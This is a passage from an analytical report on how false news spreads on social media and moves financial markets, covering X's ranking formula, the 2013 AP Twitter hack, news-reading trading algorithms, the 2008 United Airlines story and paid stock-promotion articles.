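Here *S*slow is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and *c* sets how gradually the gate opens. A post exactly at the threshold keeps half its score. Under the 2023 weights, *S*slow is 0.135 for post A and 0.027 for post B. With θ = 0.1 and *c* = 0.05, chosen here to suit these small values, A keeps 67% of its score and B keeps 19%. The two posts were tied at 0.205, but the gate reduces A's score to 0.137 and B's to 0.039.

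Real posts from the two groups differ much less than A and B do, and the effect is also much smaller. With θ at 1 and the simulation's larger scores, the gate cut low-credibility posts' share of all exposure by 5.0% and raised the share of high-credibility posts by 3.9%. These figures imply that low-credibility posts' share fell from about 44% to about 42%. With θ at 2, the cut was 8.1%. The effect had the same direction in all 46 variations that Li and Gao tried, including different ranking networks and different definitions of fast and slow.

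Changing the weights had much less effect than the gate. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74% moved exposure towards low-credibility posts, but only 1% achieved even half as much as the gate. Counting only replies and quotes achieved 7%. Switching to X's August 2026 weights made no statistically significant difference in the simulation, so the large difference between A and B in the table probably exaggerates what the switch did in practice.

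### Why the gate would miss many false reports

The paper's data don't show that misinformation spreads faster, although its title presupposes it. Among 18,884 original posts with a credibility label, low-credibility posts received on average about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones (ratio 0.33, 95% interval 0.22 to 0.51). Even among posts with equal engagement, the reconstructed formula gave low-credibility posts a lower average score, 3.9 against 4.4. So when Li and Gao write that the gate "narrows" the gap, they mean that it moves exposure away from low-credibility posts, which puts those posts further behind. The advantage that the paper attributes to X's formula is relative to a stricter formula that X has never used.

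The ratio of a third doesn't prove that X's ranking protects readers either, because Li and Gao did not adjust it for the number of followers, and a national newspaper's account can have millions. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2024) did adjust for followers, in a study of 2.7 million posts about COVID-19 and climate change from January 2023. Posts with low-credibility links received more impressions overall than posts with similar engagement from accounts of similar size. Most of the difference came from heavily shared posts by accounts with large followings. This is some evidence that the ranking favours such posts, but it is ambiguous. If two posts have equal engagement and one has more impressions, the software may have promoted it more, or the people who saw it may have reacted less often.

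A more serious problem for the gate is that unreliable websites can publish true stories and reliable ones can make mistakes. To test this, Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts without telling it how credible the linked sources were. They found that the gate moved misleading posts down slightly less than the others. They repeated the test with 851 posts that had Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate. Almost all of these notes called the post misleading. These posts relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without a note, so the gate would again move them down slightly less.

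One possible reason is that people reply to misleading posts to dispute them. The formula gives a reply the same weight whether it supports the post or disputes it, so arguing about a headline can help spread it. If this explanation is right, replies are a poor sign of quality in the cases relevant here, when a startling claim draws hundreds of requests for a source.

Li and Gao added a program that estimates from the text whether a post is misleading. At full strength, the program undid the gate's effect on posts that rely on likes and reposts. With a small weight, it pushed misleading posts down while keeping most of that effect. They trained it on only the 400 rated posts, so they present it as a proof of concept.

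The gate would also have little effect on the posts that reach the largest audiences. In the simulation, the top 10% of posts were the same with and without it. On the real platform, the most-viewed tenth of the labelled posts received 98% of the impressions. A false report that moves a market would presumably be among those most-viewed posts.

### Tests on real feeds

Audits and experiments don't depend on a simulation's assumptions, but most of them measured anger or politics rather than accuracy. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotional posts and attacks on political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. This is good evidence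 that the system amplifies hostility, but it doesn't establish whether the system favours false reports, because angry and calm posts alike can be true or false.

Two field experiments changed what people saw on X. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Showing them more or less partisan hostility shifted their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect readers, as the corrupted-information view requires, but it did not vary how many false claims participants saw.

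Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues and began to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was turned off. The ranked feed also contained fewer posts by traditional news media. This finding is the most relevant to false reports, because journalists are the people most likely to check a rumour and publish a correction, but it does not show that the ranked feed contained more falsehoods.

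The most direct experimental evidence on unreliable sources comes from *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The experiment moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 election, and they saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the ranked feed. Critics have since pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, had emergency measures against misinformation in place at the time, so its ordinary ranking may perform worse. Even so, the experiment shows that a ranked feed can carry less unreliable material than an unranked one if the company wants it to.

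Together, these studies support a narrower claim than the corrupted-information view. Ranking on X favours posts that provoke a reaction, including some false ones. It is still unclear whether ranking gives a false post more reach than an equally provocative true one.

### From election news to market rumours

None of these studies of ranking separately examines posts about shares, currencies or banks, so the link to markets is inferred from findings on elections and general news. Vosoughi and colleagues did include financial information as a category, and found that false stories in it also spread further than true ones, though by a smaller margin than in politics. Their data come mostly from the years before ranking was introduced, so they show that people like to share false financial news, but not what effect ranking has on its spread.

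The software probably matters less for a market rumour, at least at first. Li and Gao's simulation spreads a post's audience over 24 hourly steps, with roughly a sixth of it in the first, whereas the price rise in April 2025 was over in about ten minutes. In so short a time, a rumour's reach may depend largely on how many traders already follow an account and have its posts open on a screen. The simulation also leaves out the new viewers that reposts bring, so it cannot show whether a rumour spreads faster as large accounts repeat it. In addition, breaking-news accounts often post a line of text with no link, which Li and Gao's method could not have labelled.

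Ranking has more time to affect the spread of a rumour about a bank, which can circulate for a day or more while depositors decide what to do. An accurate warning from a worried customer is likely to draw similar replies, reposts and copied links to an invented one, and the formula would reward both, which favours the vulnerability view. X holds records that could test this, because they show how many impressions true and false financial posts received each minute from followers and non-followers.

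## Whether trading algorithms magnify or correct a false headline

A trading program can act on a headline in less than a second, before most people have seen it. Critics of automated trading argue that this speed magnifies price errors, because programs trade before anyone has checked the claim. Defenders argue that it also shortens those errors, because programs move the price back as soon as the truth comes out. Both can be right, since an error can be larger but end sooner.

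### From headline to order

A news-reading algorithm usually starts with a feed of articles that a data firm has already labelled. RavenPack, one of the main suppliers, scans the Dow Jones newswire and sends out its labels about 300 milliseconds after an article appears, according to *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015). One label gives the subject, such as a completed acquisition, and the company's part in it. Another scores the article's relevance to that company from 0 to 100. An article about an acquisition scores 100 for the company making it and about 20 for a bank advising on it. A third label scores the tone from 0 (bad news) to 100 (good news). RavenPack advised clients to use only articles with a relevance of at least 90, and share prices did not react to the rest.

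A trading firm also needs to know whether a story is new, because prices have usually already reacted to an old one. Software can estimate this by comparing an article with earlier coverage. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, did so for 4.57 million articles about American companies and found that 55% were follow-ups to a story already running.

The firm then writes a rule that turns the labels into an order, such as selling a company's shares whenever a new article has a relevance above 90 and a tone below 20. Some systems are cruder. Irene Aldridge, a consultant to hedge funds, says in Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* that many programs just count positive and negative words.

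None of these labels measures whether a story is true. The closest substitute is the story's source, since a firm can set its program to give more weight to an established news agency than to a blog. This fails when the agency makes a mistake or loses control of its account.

### From order to price

The firms on the other side of these orders are often *market makers*, which stand ready to buy and sell and live off the *spread*, the gap between their two prices. In the model that Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, adapt from earlier work, the spread is just wide enough for the earnings from ordinary investors to cover the losses to traders who have seen the news first. If every piece of news moves the price by the same amount *J*, the condition simplifies to

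*a*(*J* − *h*) = *bh*,

where *h* is half the spread, *a* is how often news arrives and *b* is how often ordinary investors place orders. Suppose news moves the price by 10 cents and ordinary orders arrive nine times as often as news. Then *h* is 1 cent and the spread is 2 cents. If news becomes three times as frequent, the spread widens to 5 cents. A false headline has the same effect as a true one, because the market maker can't tell them apart. Its safest response is to cancel its quotes until it knows more.

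With fewer quotes available, each order moves the price further. The usual formula comes from a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle:

price change = λ × net order flow.

Net order flow is the value of orders to buy at the prices on offer minus the value of orders to sell at them. λ measures how much the price moves for a given net order flow. If λ is 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percent) per $10 million, $500 million of net buying raises the price by 50 basis points. If programs withdraw quotes and liquidity falls to a third of its usual level, λ triples and the same buying raises the price by 150 basis points. This larger rise does not require anyone else to believe the headline, so some of the magnification comes from programs that withdraw quotes rather than from programs that trade on the text.

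News about the whole economy often reaches index futures first. These are contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how a fall in futures prices spreads when other traders buy the cheaper futures and sell index funds or individual shares, which lowers the share prices of companies that have nothing to do with the original orders.

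Falling prices also trigger *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level. In the example with reduced liquidity, $100 million of these orders would lower the price by another 30 basis points. The move reverses when traders learn that the report is false or decide the price has gone too far. They close their positions, and market makers return. Market makers can also move their quotes back, so the price can recover with little trading.

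### The Associated Press hack of 2013

At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and in 2016 the US Department of Justice announced charges against members of the group, including for the false post. Unlike the tariff headline of April 2025, this was clearly disinformation.

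The post was also easy to believe because bombs had gone off at the Boston Marathon the week before. AP had millions of followers, who reposted the message 4,000 times in under five minutes, according to R&D World. Baldauf and Mollner's reconstruction gives the most exact times for the fall and the first denials. The best accounts of the rest are in Dawn, Gandel's *Tweet Retreat* (2013) and the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2013).

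| Time (p.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:07:50 | The false post appears | Baldauf and Mollner |
| about 1:08:05 | High-frequency traders first react | Gandel |
| about 1:10 | A fund tracking the S&P 500 reaches its low, down 95 basis points | Baldauf and Mollner |
| 1:10:02 | An AP writer posts that hackers have the account | Baldauf and Mollner |
| 1:10:06 | A reporter in the White House basement posts that the account seems hacked | Baldauf and Mollner |
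| 1:11 | Dataminr, a firm that scans Twitter for investors, warns clients of a probable hack; prices are already recovering | Carrier Management |
| 1:18 | The Dow Jones index has regained its whole loss of 143 points | Dawn |

The best-known estimate of the damage is about $136 billion. International Business Times explains that it comes from multiplying the S&P 500's fall of 0.93% by the value of all its shares, about $14.6 trillion. Dawn gives a similar figure but wrongly describes it as the value of the shares that investors sold. ForexLive (2013) puts actual trading in the main S&P 500 futures between 1:09 and 1:12 at only around $20 billion, about 13% of an average day's volume. Every contract had a buyer as well as a seller, so this figure doesn't measure net selling and can't be used to calculate λ.

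Liquidity fell, as the theory predicts. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* reports that traders in bond futures saw spreads widen sharply, and Carrier Management blames both cancelled quotes and stop-loss orders for deepening the fall in shares. In Toronto, however, the index fund in the table had almost always traded at the minimum spread of one cent, and the spread was only occasionally wider after the post.

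It is still uncertain whether any program sold because of the words in the post. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, thought people sold first. He told Gandel that high-frequency traders took 15 seconds to react, whereas most algorithms respond within milliseconds, and usually only to particular events such as the monthly jobs figures. On this account, programs that follow prices joined in once the selling had begun. Others interviewed by Dawn thought the fall was too fast for people to have caused it. Rich Brown, head of a Thomson Reuters unit that sold machine-readable news, said even the slowest computer couldn't miss the combination of "explosions", "Obama" and "White House". But Brown's own service left Twitter out of its feeds because there was too much noise.

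Hunsader's timing is the strongest evidence that people rather than programs reacted to the headline, since 15 seconds is long enough for a person to read twelve words and far longer than a fast program needs. It is not conclusive, because market data show when orders arrived but not why. Either way, automated trading could have magnified the fall without reading the headline, because a program can respond to readers' trades by selling when prices drop or cancelling its quotes when other buyers disappear.

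Baldauf and Mollner used Toronto's records, which identify the brokers behind most trades, to work out who bore the cost. They compared brokers whose clients tended to be fast with those whose clients tended to be slow. In roughly the first 20 seconds, fast market makers cancelled outdated quotes, so slower ones made more of the unprofitable trades. Over the next two minutes or so, the fast ones were first in the queue at the new prices and made more of the profitable trades. Overall, a faster broker's profits from supplying liquidity rose by 79 Canadian cents a second relative to a slower broker's. The calculation uses prices at 1:10, just before the denials, so it measures who would have gained if the report had been true.

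The errors were also selective. Of 2,367 securities in Toronto, 489 fell and 219 rose. Mining shares tended to rise and financial shares tended to fall. These would be plausible responses to a real attack, which makes the error harder for a program to detect from prices alone.

### Errors in the labels

The hack can't show how much news-reading software adds to a price move, because people and programs were reacting to the same post. RavenPack's mistakes provide a cleaner test. The company relabeled old articles with each new version of its software, so von Beschwitz and colleagues could find articles that the old software had wrongly rated as highly relevant to a company. Subscribers' programs had received a false signal, but anyone who read the article could see that it hardly concerned the company.

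Share prices initially moved about as much as they did after articles that really were relevant. After about 30 seconds the move began to reverse, and most of it had disappeared within two minutes. The researchers suggest that programs traded on the label and that people then read the article and corrected the price. Nobody could trade on these labels until the service began in April 2009. The price reaction in the first five seconds was significantly stronger after that date than for similar articles before it. The later reversal was about as large as the extra reaction, but it was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were few such articles.

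When RavenPack correctly labelled an article as relevant, prices adjusted faster than when it overlooked a similar article. The share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher, an increase of about a tenth. But liquidity also fell more in those five seconds. In the published version of the study, von Beschwitz and colleagues (2020) describe the price distortions from inaccurate labels as small and quickly corrected.

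This is good evidence that software can cause a price error and that people can soon correct it, but it may understate how long the error lasts when the headline itself is false. A person can spot a wrong label by reading the article. No one could tell from the AP post alone whether there had been an explosion, so someone had to check with the White House or AP. Thirty seconds is therefore closer to the minimum time needed to correct a false report than to the typical time.

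### Fast traders in calm and stressed markets

Most high-frequency trading responds to prices and orders, not to text, so its general record matters as well. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, studied 26 high-frequency firms' trades in 120 American shares in 2008 and 2009. They used a statistical model to divide each price into two parts:

price = lasting value + temporary error.

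When the high-frequency trading firms traded at prices already on offer, they tended to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors. They did so on the most volatile days as well as on average. They also supplied liquidity around major economic announcements. On this evidence, high-frequency trading usually makes prices more accurate.

The firms' trades predicted price changes over only three or four seconds, but a false headline can keep a price wrong for minutes. Many of the errors the firms corrected also probably came from large investors' orders moving prices. Until someone exposes a false headline, the price change it causes looks lasting, and a program that trades in the direction of lasting changes may reinforce it.

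Kirilenko and colleagues examined a market under much greater strain. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. No false report was involved. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made the program sell faster.

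High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries bought some of these contracts at first, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. As prices fell, high-frequency traders as a group kept trading in much the same way, but they did not expand their holdings to absorb the selling. At the worst point, the buy orders waiting in the futures market had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. If λ is inversely proportional to the size of those orders, it had risen more than a hundredfold. Prices steadied after the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds.

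The two studies are compatible. Fast traders can correct an error if the orders behind it are small enough for them to absorb, but most of them hold little stock and avoid large risks. A false headline that triggers more selling than they can absorb will move prices until slower investors with more money start buying. This supports the vulnerability view, since the outcome depends on liquidity at least as much as on the headline.

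### Language models as readers

Trading firms can now use large language models, which take account of a whole article instead of counting words. This should prevent some mistakes, such as treating an adviser to a merger as the buyer, but it does not necessarily help a program recognise an overreaction.

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave several language models news about S&P 500 companies published before 9:15 a.m., with names, dates and price moves removed, and asked how each share would perform. They fixed their methods before looking at results for January to July 2026. The correlation between the commercial models' answers and the overnight price move was about 0.075, which is weak but useful to a trader who can act in time. The correlation with the move after the market opened was about zero, because other traders had already priced in the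 news.

The researchers also told the models how far each price had moved, but no model could determine whether the reaction was too large or too small for the news. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better software will trade against exaggerated moves. However, the test used genuine company news, and the models could not look for a second source. A program that waits for confirmation might do better with a false headline, but it would react late to true ones.

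Ordinary headlines also move prices much less than the famous hoaxes did. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) measured ten large companies' returns relative to the market after headlines that reported a new fact. Headlines published during trading hours had little effect. On average, prices moved 0.31% against the direction of news about earnings and forecasts, and 0.20% in the direction of other news. The larger moves followed headlines published when the exchange was closed. A false claim about one company's routine business may therefore cause only a small price move for trading programs to magnify.

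A price reversal doesn't prove that a report was false, because investors can also overreact to accurate news. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that prices tended to reverse their initial move after vaguer stories, such as commentary on the economy or changes of leadership, but kept drifting in the direction of the news when it contained hard numbers.

### Why trusted sources cause larger errors

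A trader who sees a new headline can act at once or check it first. *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals* (Dugast and Foucault, 2014) models this choice. Suppose a share costs 100 and will be worth 105 if a headline is true and still 100 if it is false. A fast trader buys at 101. A careful trader checks the claim and buys only if it is true, but by then the price is 104. If the headline is true with probability *q*, the fast trader's expected profit is 4*q* − (1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 1, and the careful trader's is *q*. Trading fast has the higher expected profit whenever *q* is above a quarter.

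When a source is right nine times in ten, the fast trader expects to make 3.5 and the careful one 0.9. The fast trader expects to lose 0.5 by acting on an obscure account that is right one time in ten. More traders will therefore skip the check when a source is reliable, so its rare mistakes can move prices further than those of an unreliable source. The AP hack fits this pattern. Carrier Management reports that earlier hoaxes had come from newly created accounts, which were easier to recognise as suspect.

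RavenPack's clients seem to have behaved in the same way. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that RavenPack's tone scores had almost twice the effect on prices in the first five seconds when their past accuracy for the industry was one standard deviation higher. Traders might also not want to wait for a rumour to be confirmed, because most of the gain came early in the data of Kargarzadeh and colleagues. A company's shares moved by an average of 0.36% in the rumour's direction on the day of the rumour, and there was almost no further gain when the next ordinary report on the same subject appeared. That report did not always confirm the rumour, so the figures don't show how many rumours were true.

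Dugast and Foucault's model predicts that cheaper fast trading will make prices more accurate in general but sudden crashes and recoveries more frequent. The evidence is broadly consistent with this. Fast trading helps correct errors sooner when they are visible in prices or in the text, such as a wrong label. It helps much less with a false statement of fact, because programs still have to wait for someone who knows the truth. In 2013 that wait lasted 132 seconds, and prices started to recover at about the moment it ended. In April 2025 traders' doubts reversed the price move before the official denial, but only after several minutes.

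Cheap, fast signals may also make prices less informative over time, even if every false headline is corrected within minutes. In a later version of their paper, Dugast and Foucault argue that investors have less reason to pay for careful research when prices already reflect quick, imprecise information.

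## How far prices move and whether they recover

A share that returns to its old price after a false report hasn't necessarily recovered. If similar shares rose by 3% in the meantime, it is probably still about 3% too low. To measure the damage, researchers need to estimate what the price would have been without the report, and the standard method is an *event study*.

### Measuring a price error

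An event study splits a share's return into a part that the market's movement explains and a remainder, the *abnormal return*:

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ).

Here *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the market's return, *β* is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and *α* is the share's usual return when the market's return is zero. Researchers estimate *α* and *β* from earlier data, often about a year's worth.

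Suppose a share with an *α* of 0 and a *β* of 1.2 falls by 6% on the day of a false report, while the market falls by 1%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the share's fall, so the abnormal return is −6% − (0 + 1.2 × −1%) = −4.8%.

The abnormal returns on the following days show whether the price recovers. If they are 2.5%, 1.5% and 0.8%, the running total returns to zero and the fall has fully reversed. If they are all close to zero, the total stays near −4.8%, and investors may still believe the report or something else may have caused the fall.

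Researchers can estimate the normal return in several ways. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), an event study of company reports, used three: the share's own average over the past year, a regression on the Thai market index, and a five-factor model that also accounts for characteristics such as company size and profitability. The choice makes little difference over an hour, when normal returns are close to zero, but can matter over several weeks.

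Kargarzadeh and colleagues compared share returns after news that was neither good nor bad with a simple benchmark, *β* times the return on the S&P 500, with no *α*. In the month after neutral news, small companies' shares fell behind this benchmark by 0.92% and large companies' by 0.34%. Shares with no recent news also fell behind, by 0.74% for small companies and 0.59% for large ones, so publicity can't explain most of the drift. A researcher who ignored this drift might conclude that investors were slowly reversing their reaction to good news. Kargarzadeh and colleagues therefore subtract the drift of similar-sized companies that had neutral news.

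Chance is also a bigger problem over long periods. If a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day, the standard deviation of the running total is 2% × √5, or 4.5%, after five days and 15.5% after sixty. A fall of 4.8% stands out on the first day, but the same total fall after five days could easily be due to chance. This uncertainty seriously limits studies of a single hoax, and averaging many events reduces it.

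### The United Airlines bankruptcy story

The best-documented case began on Sunday 7 September 2008. A *Chicago Tribune* article from December 2002, about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company, reportedly appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. No date on the page clearly showed that the story was from 2002. A Google News program indexed it, and on Monday someone at a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for professionals. The error was apparently accidental, which would make it misinformation rather than disinformation.

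*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs the day from press reports and trading data. A dash means the paper gives no price.

| Time on 8 September | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | | $12.30 |
| about 10:53 | The summary reaches Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| about 10:57 | The price begins to plunge | – |
| 11:00 | Lowest price | $3.00 |
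| about 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg terminals | – |
| about 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading in the share | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | halted |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg explains that the story dates from 2002 | halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

At their lowest point, United's shares had lost 76% of their value. If traders thought a share was worth $12 in a healthy company and $1 in a bankrupt one, a price of $3 implies that they put the probability of bankruptcy at 82%. But some of the fall may have come from a shortage of buyers, since the price more than doubled before anyone had published a denial. The article also gave the share price as 97 cents, which careful readers could have recognized as wrong.

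The shares closed 11.2% down, although Bloomberg had published the explanation an hour before trading resumed. To find out how long the error lasted, Carvalho and colleagues estimated a more detailed version of the event-study formula. It predicted United's return from the returns on crude oil, the S&P 500 and an index of airline shares. These three factors had explained about 40% of the variation in United's return over the previous six months.

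For the rest of that week, the share price was on average 19% below the model's prediction. The gap had almost closed by 16 September, the seventh trading day, when it averaged 1.6%. From then until 24 September it averaged 0.3%.

The size of the gap is less certain than it appears from these figures. The part of United's return not explained by the model had a standard deviation of about 6% a day, or 13% over five days. The shortfall was clearly unusual until Wednesday, but by Friday's close it was only slightly more than one standard deviation. The best evidence of a lasting error is that the price then returned to the predicted level and stayed there, since a gap caused by unrelated bad news would not be expected to close.

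Carvalho and colleagues looked for an explanation but found none. Low liquidity seems unlikely because the spread was 6 cents at Monday's close but never more than 3 cents at the close on the following days, and trading volume was normal or higher. If investors had become warier of news about United, the share price should have been more volatile than usual, but it was not. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed the next week, but adding a measure of American banks' health to the model barely changed the results.

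The article also pushed down shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways, which it was not about. Their shares fell by between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest points and closed between 2.5% and 5.3% down. They took about as long to recover as United's. A wider airline index dipped only modestly and recovered the same day, so the contagion was mostly limited to United's closest rivals.

The noise view does not predict that a pricing error will last a week after a false report is clearly corrected. But Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011) point out in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* that a week is a long time for a share price but probably a short time for a company planning its investments. The episode is therefore good evidence that prices can be slow to correct, but weak evidence of harm to the wider economy.

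### Paid articles about small companies

Misleading articles on investment websites provide many more cases. In 2017, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, announced action against 27 firms and individuals (*Payments for Bullish Articles on Stocks Must Be Disclosed to Investors*). Companies had hired promoters, who secretly paid writers to praise the companies' shares. More than 250 articles falsely stated that the companies had not paid the writers.

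These denials were disinformation, but the articles' other claims are harder to classify. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *SEC Files Enforcement Actions Against Multiple Defendants In "Trolling-Type" Scheme* (2017), the SEC did not allege that the articles misstated facts about the companies. A hired writer can exaggerate a company's prospects and still turn out to be right. Studies of these articles therefore measure the effect of deceptive promotion, which may differ from the effect of false statements about a company.

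In *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, Clarke, Chen and colleagues used the 2017 cases to study articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where independent contributors write about shares. The promotional articles attracted more attention than legitimate ones. Readers who commented could not recognise the promotional articles, and the site's editors did little better. Yet trading volume rose less and prices reacted less than they did after legitimate articles.

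Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018) describes an earlier draft with a different price result, in which promotional articles had 82% more page views but prices did not react significantly differently to them than to a matched set of legitimate articles. Investors who believed both kinds of article would also react equally to them, so this result does not prove that investors had seen through the promotion, as Advisor Perspectives claimed it did. The published finding of a smaller reaction to promotional articles is better evidence of scepticism.

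It is still unclear why investors discounted promotional articles they couldn't identify as promotional. They may have distrusted articles about very small companies. The promoted companies in the draft were worth $41.3 million on average, about a thousandth of the average for companies with legitimate articles. Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha* also reports Cornell University research suggesting that investors were wary of anonymous articles before the SEC began its investigation.

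*Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019), a draft of a study published later, reported larger effects. The sample had 171 paid articles by 20 writers about 47 listed companies. Much of the material came from Rick Pearson, a Seeking Alpha contributor who was offered money for such articles, pretended to accept and passed the evidence to the SEC. In the three days after a paid article, trading volume rose by about 50% more than after other articles, and volatility by about 40% more.

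Prices moved much more slowly. Shares of small companies rose after a paid article, relative to days with genuine articles, then lost the whole gain within a year. The draft's introduction reports a rise of 8% over six months and an eventual loss of 2.5%, but its detailed results show a peak of 13% after about 60 trading days and a loss of 5% after a year. Shares of larger companies in the sample began to fall immediately.

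Over a year, chance could account for much of this. Suppose the abnormal return of a tiny company has a standard deviation of 5% a day. The cumulative abnormal return, averaged over 47 unrelated companies, would then have a standard deviation of 5.6% after 60 days and about 11.5% after 250. Luck could explain the final loss of 5%, but would be an unlikely explanation for the peak of 13%. The articles were only part of each campaign. Companies tended to issue press releases and official filings in the same week, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with Seeking Alpha.

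Shares of Galena Biopharma, the first company in the SEC's investigation, rose from about $2 in the summer of 2013 to more than $7 in January 2014, while promoters published at least a dozen articles about the company. Galena raised $32.6 million in September 2013 by selling new shares and other securities, and seven insiders sold shares for more than $16 million early in 2014. The price dropped sharply as news of the insiders' sales came out. A ten-minute price error may only transfer money between traders, but during a longer one a company can sell new shares at an inflated price and get money that investors might otherwise have put to better use.

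### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies agree that promotional articles attract readers and that readers can't recognise them. They disagree about whether investors react more strongly to these articles or to legitimate ones. One likely reason is the choice of comparison. In Kogan and colleagues' draft, an ordinary article raised trading volume by 81% for the smallest companies but only 8% for the largest. Because the paid articles were mostly about small companies, comparing them with articles about companies of all sizes could make them look more influential than they were. A matched comparison would remove some of this bias.

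The cases differ too. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC is more likely to prosecute promotions that had a large effect. In their sample, 81% of the articles from Pearson and the SEC were about healthcare companies. They also examined a much larger set of articles, which a language program had classified as probably fake or probably genuine. The probably fake articles had no more effect on trading volume than the probably genuine ones, except in small companies with many individual investors. In this set too, small companies' share prices rose by about 5% over six months and then fell back.

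The evidence as a whole suggests that paid articles can temporarily move the share prices of the smallest companies, but it does not show that they can move those of large companies.

### Lower trading after the fraud became public

Investors who learn that some articles are fake may stop trusting all of them. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) tests this using the exposure of the Galena scheme in February and March 2014, when journalists described the scheme and the company admitted that the SEC was investigating. The paper reports that trading volume in small companies fell by 23.5% and price volatility by 1.3% between the six months before the exposure and the six months after it. The 2019 draft reported a 35% fall in volume.

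Several details in the draft suggest that the cause was distrust and not a general lull in trading:

- The reaction to articles on the Motley Fool, a similar website that the SEC was not investigating, also weakened.
- The reaction to stories in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* did not weaken, and neither did the reaction to press releases or official filings.
- Readers' comments mentioned "fake" or "fraud" more often than before, although these words were no more common under the fake articles than under genuine ones.
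- The fall was smaller for writers with many followers and for articles that discussed earnings, which readers can check.

This is some of the best evidence for the corrupted-information view's claim that falsehoods damage trust in accurate reports. But the damage did not extend to newspapers or company filings. It may also have been useful for people to trade a little less on anonymous articles, since before the exposure they couldn't distinguish these from advertisements.

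### Fake articles before earnings announcements

Companies publish their profits every quarter, usually on a date that investors know in advance. In *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, Liu and Moss (2022) found that apparently fake Seeking Alpha articles were most common the day before these announcements. Their number returned to normal within two days of the announcement. Genuine articles peaked the day after it and stayed frequent for eight days. The study covers 125,475 articles from 2006 to 2018.

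Liu and Moss suggest that writers want to publish while investors are paying attention but can't yet check a claim against the company's figures. This explanation fits two further results: the increase was larger before announcements that more people searched for on Google, and it did not occur among fake articles unrelated to accounting. Companies that published more forecasts and clearer annual reports attracted fewer fake articles.

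However, Kogan and colleagues used a language program to decide which articles were "fake". It looks for habits that psychologists associate with lying, such as rarely using "I" and often using words like "could". They tested it on their 171 paid articles and 334 unpaid articles by the same writers. The program labelled 18 articles as fake, and 17 of those were paid articles, but it missed the other 154 paid articles.

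The accuracy of 17 out of 18 would be lower on the website as a whole, where fakes are rarer. Kogan and colleagues estimate that 2.8% of Seeking Alpha articles are fake, or 280 in every 10,000. The program would catch about 10% of these, or 28. It would also mislabel about 0.3% of the 9,720 genuine articles, or 29, so roughly half of the articles it labelled as fake would be genuine. This is similar to Kogan and colleagues' own estimate that the articles the program labelled as fake had an average probability of 45% of being fake.

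This weakens the finding about timing. On the day before an announcement, honest writers discuss what the results could be, and the program may misclassify some of their cautious wording as deceptive. The pattern may still be real, but confirming it would require checking it against known fakes.

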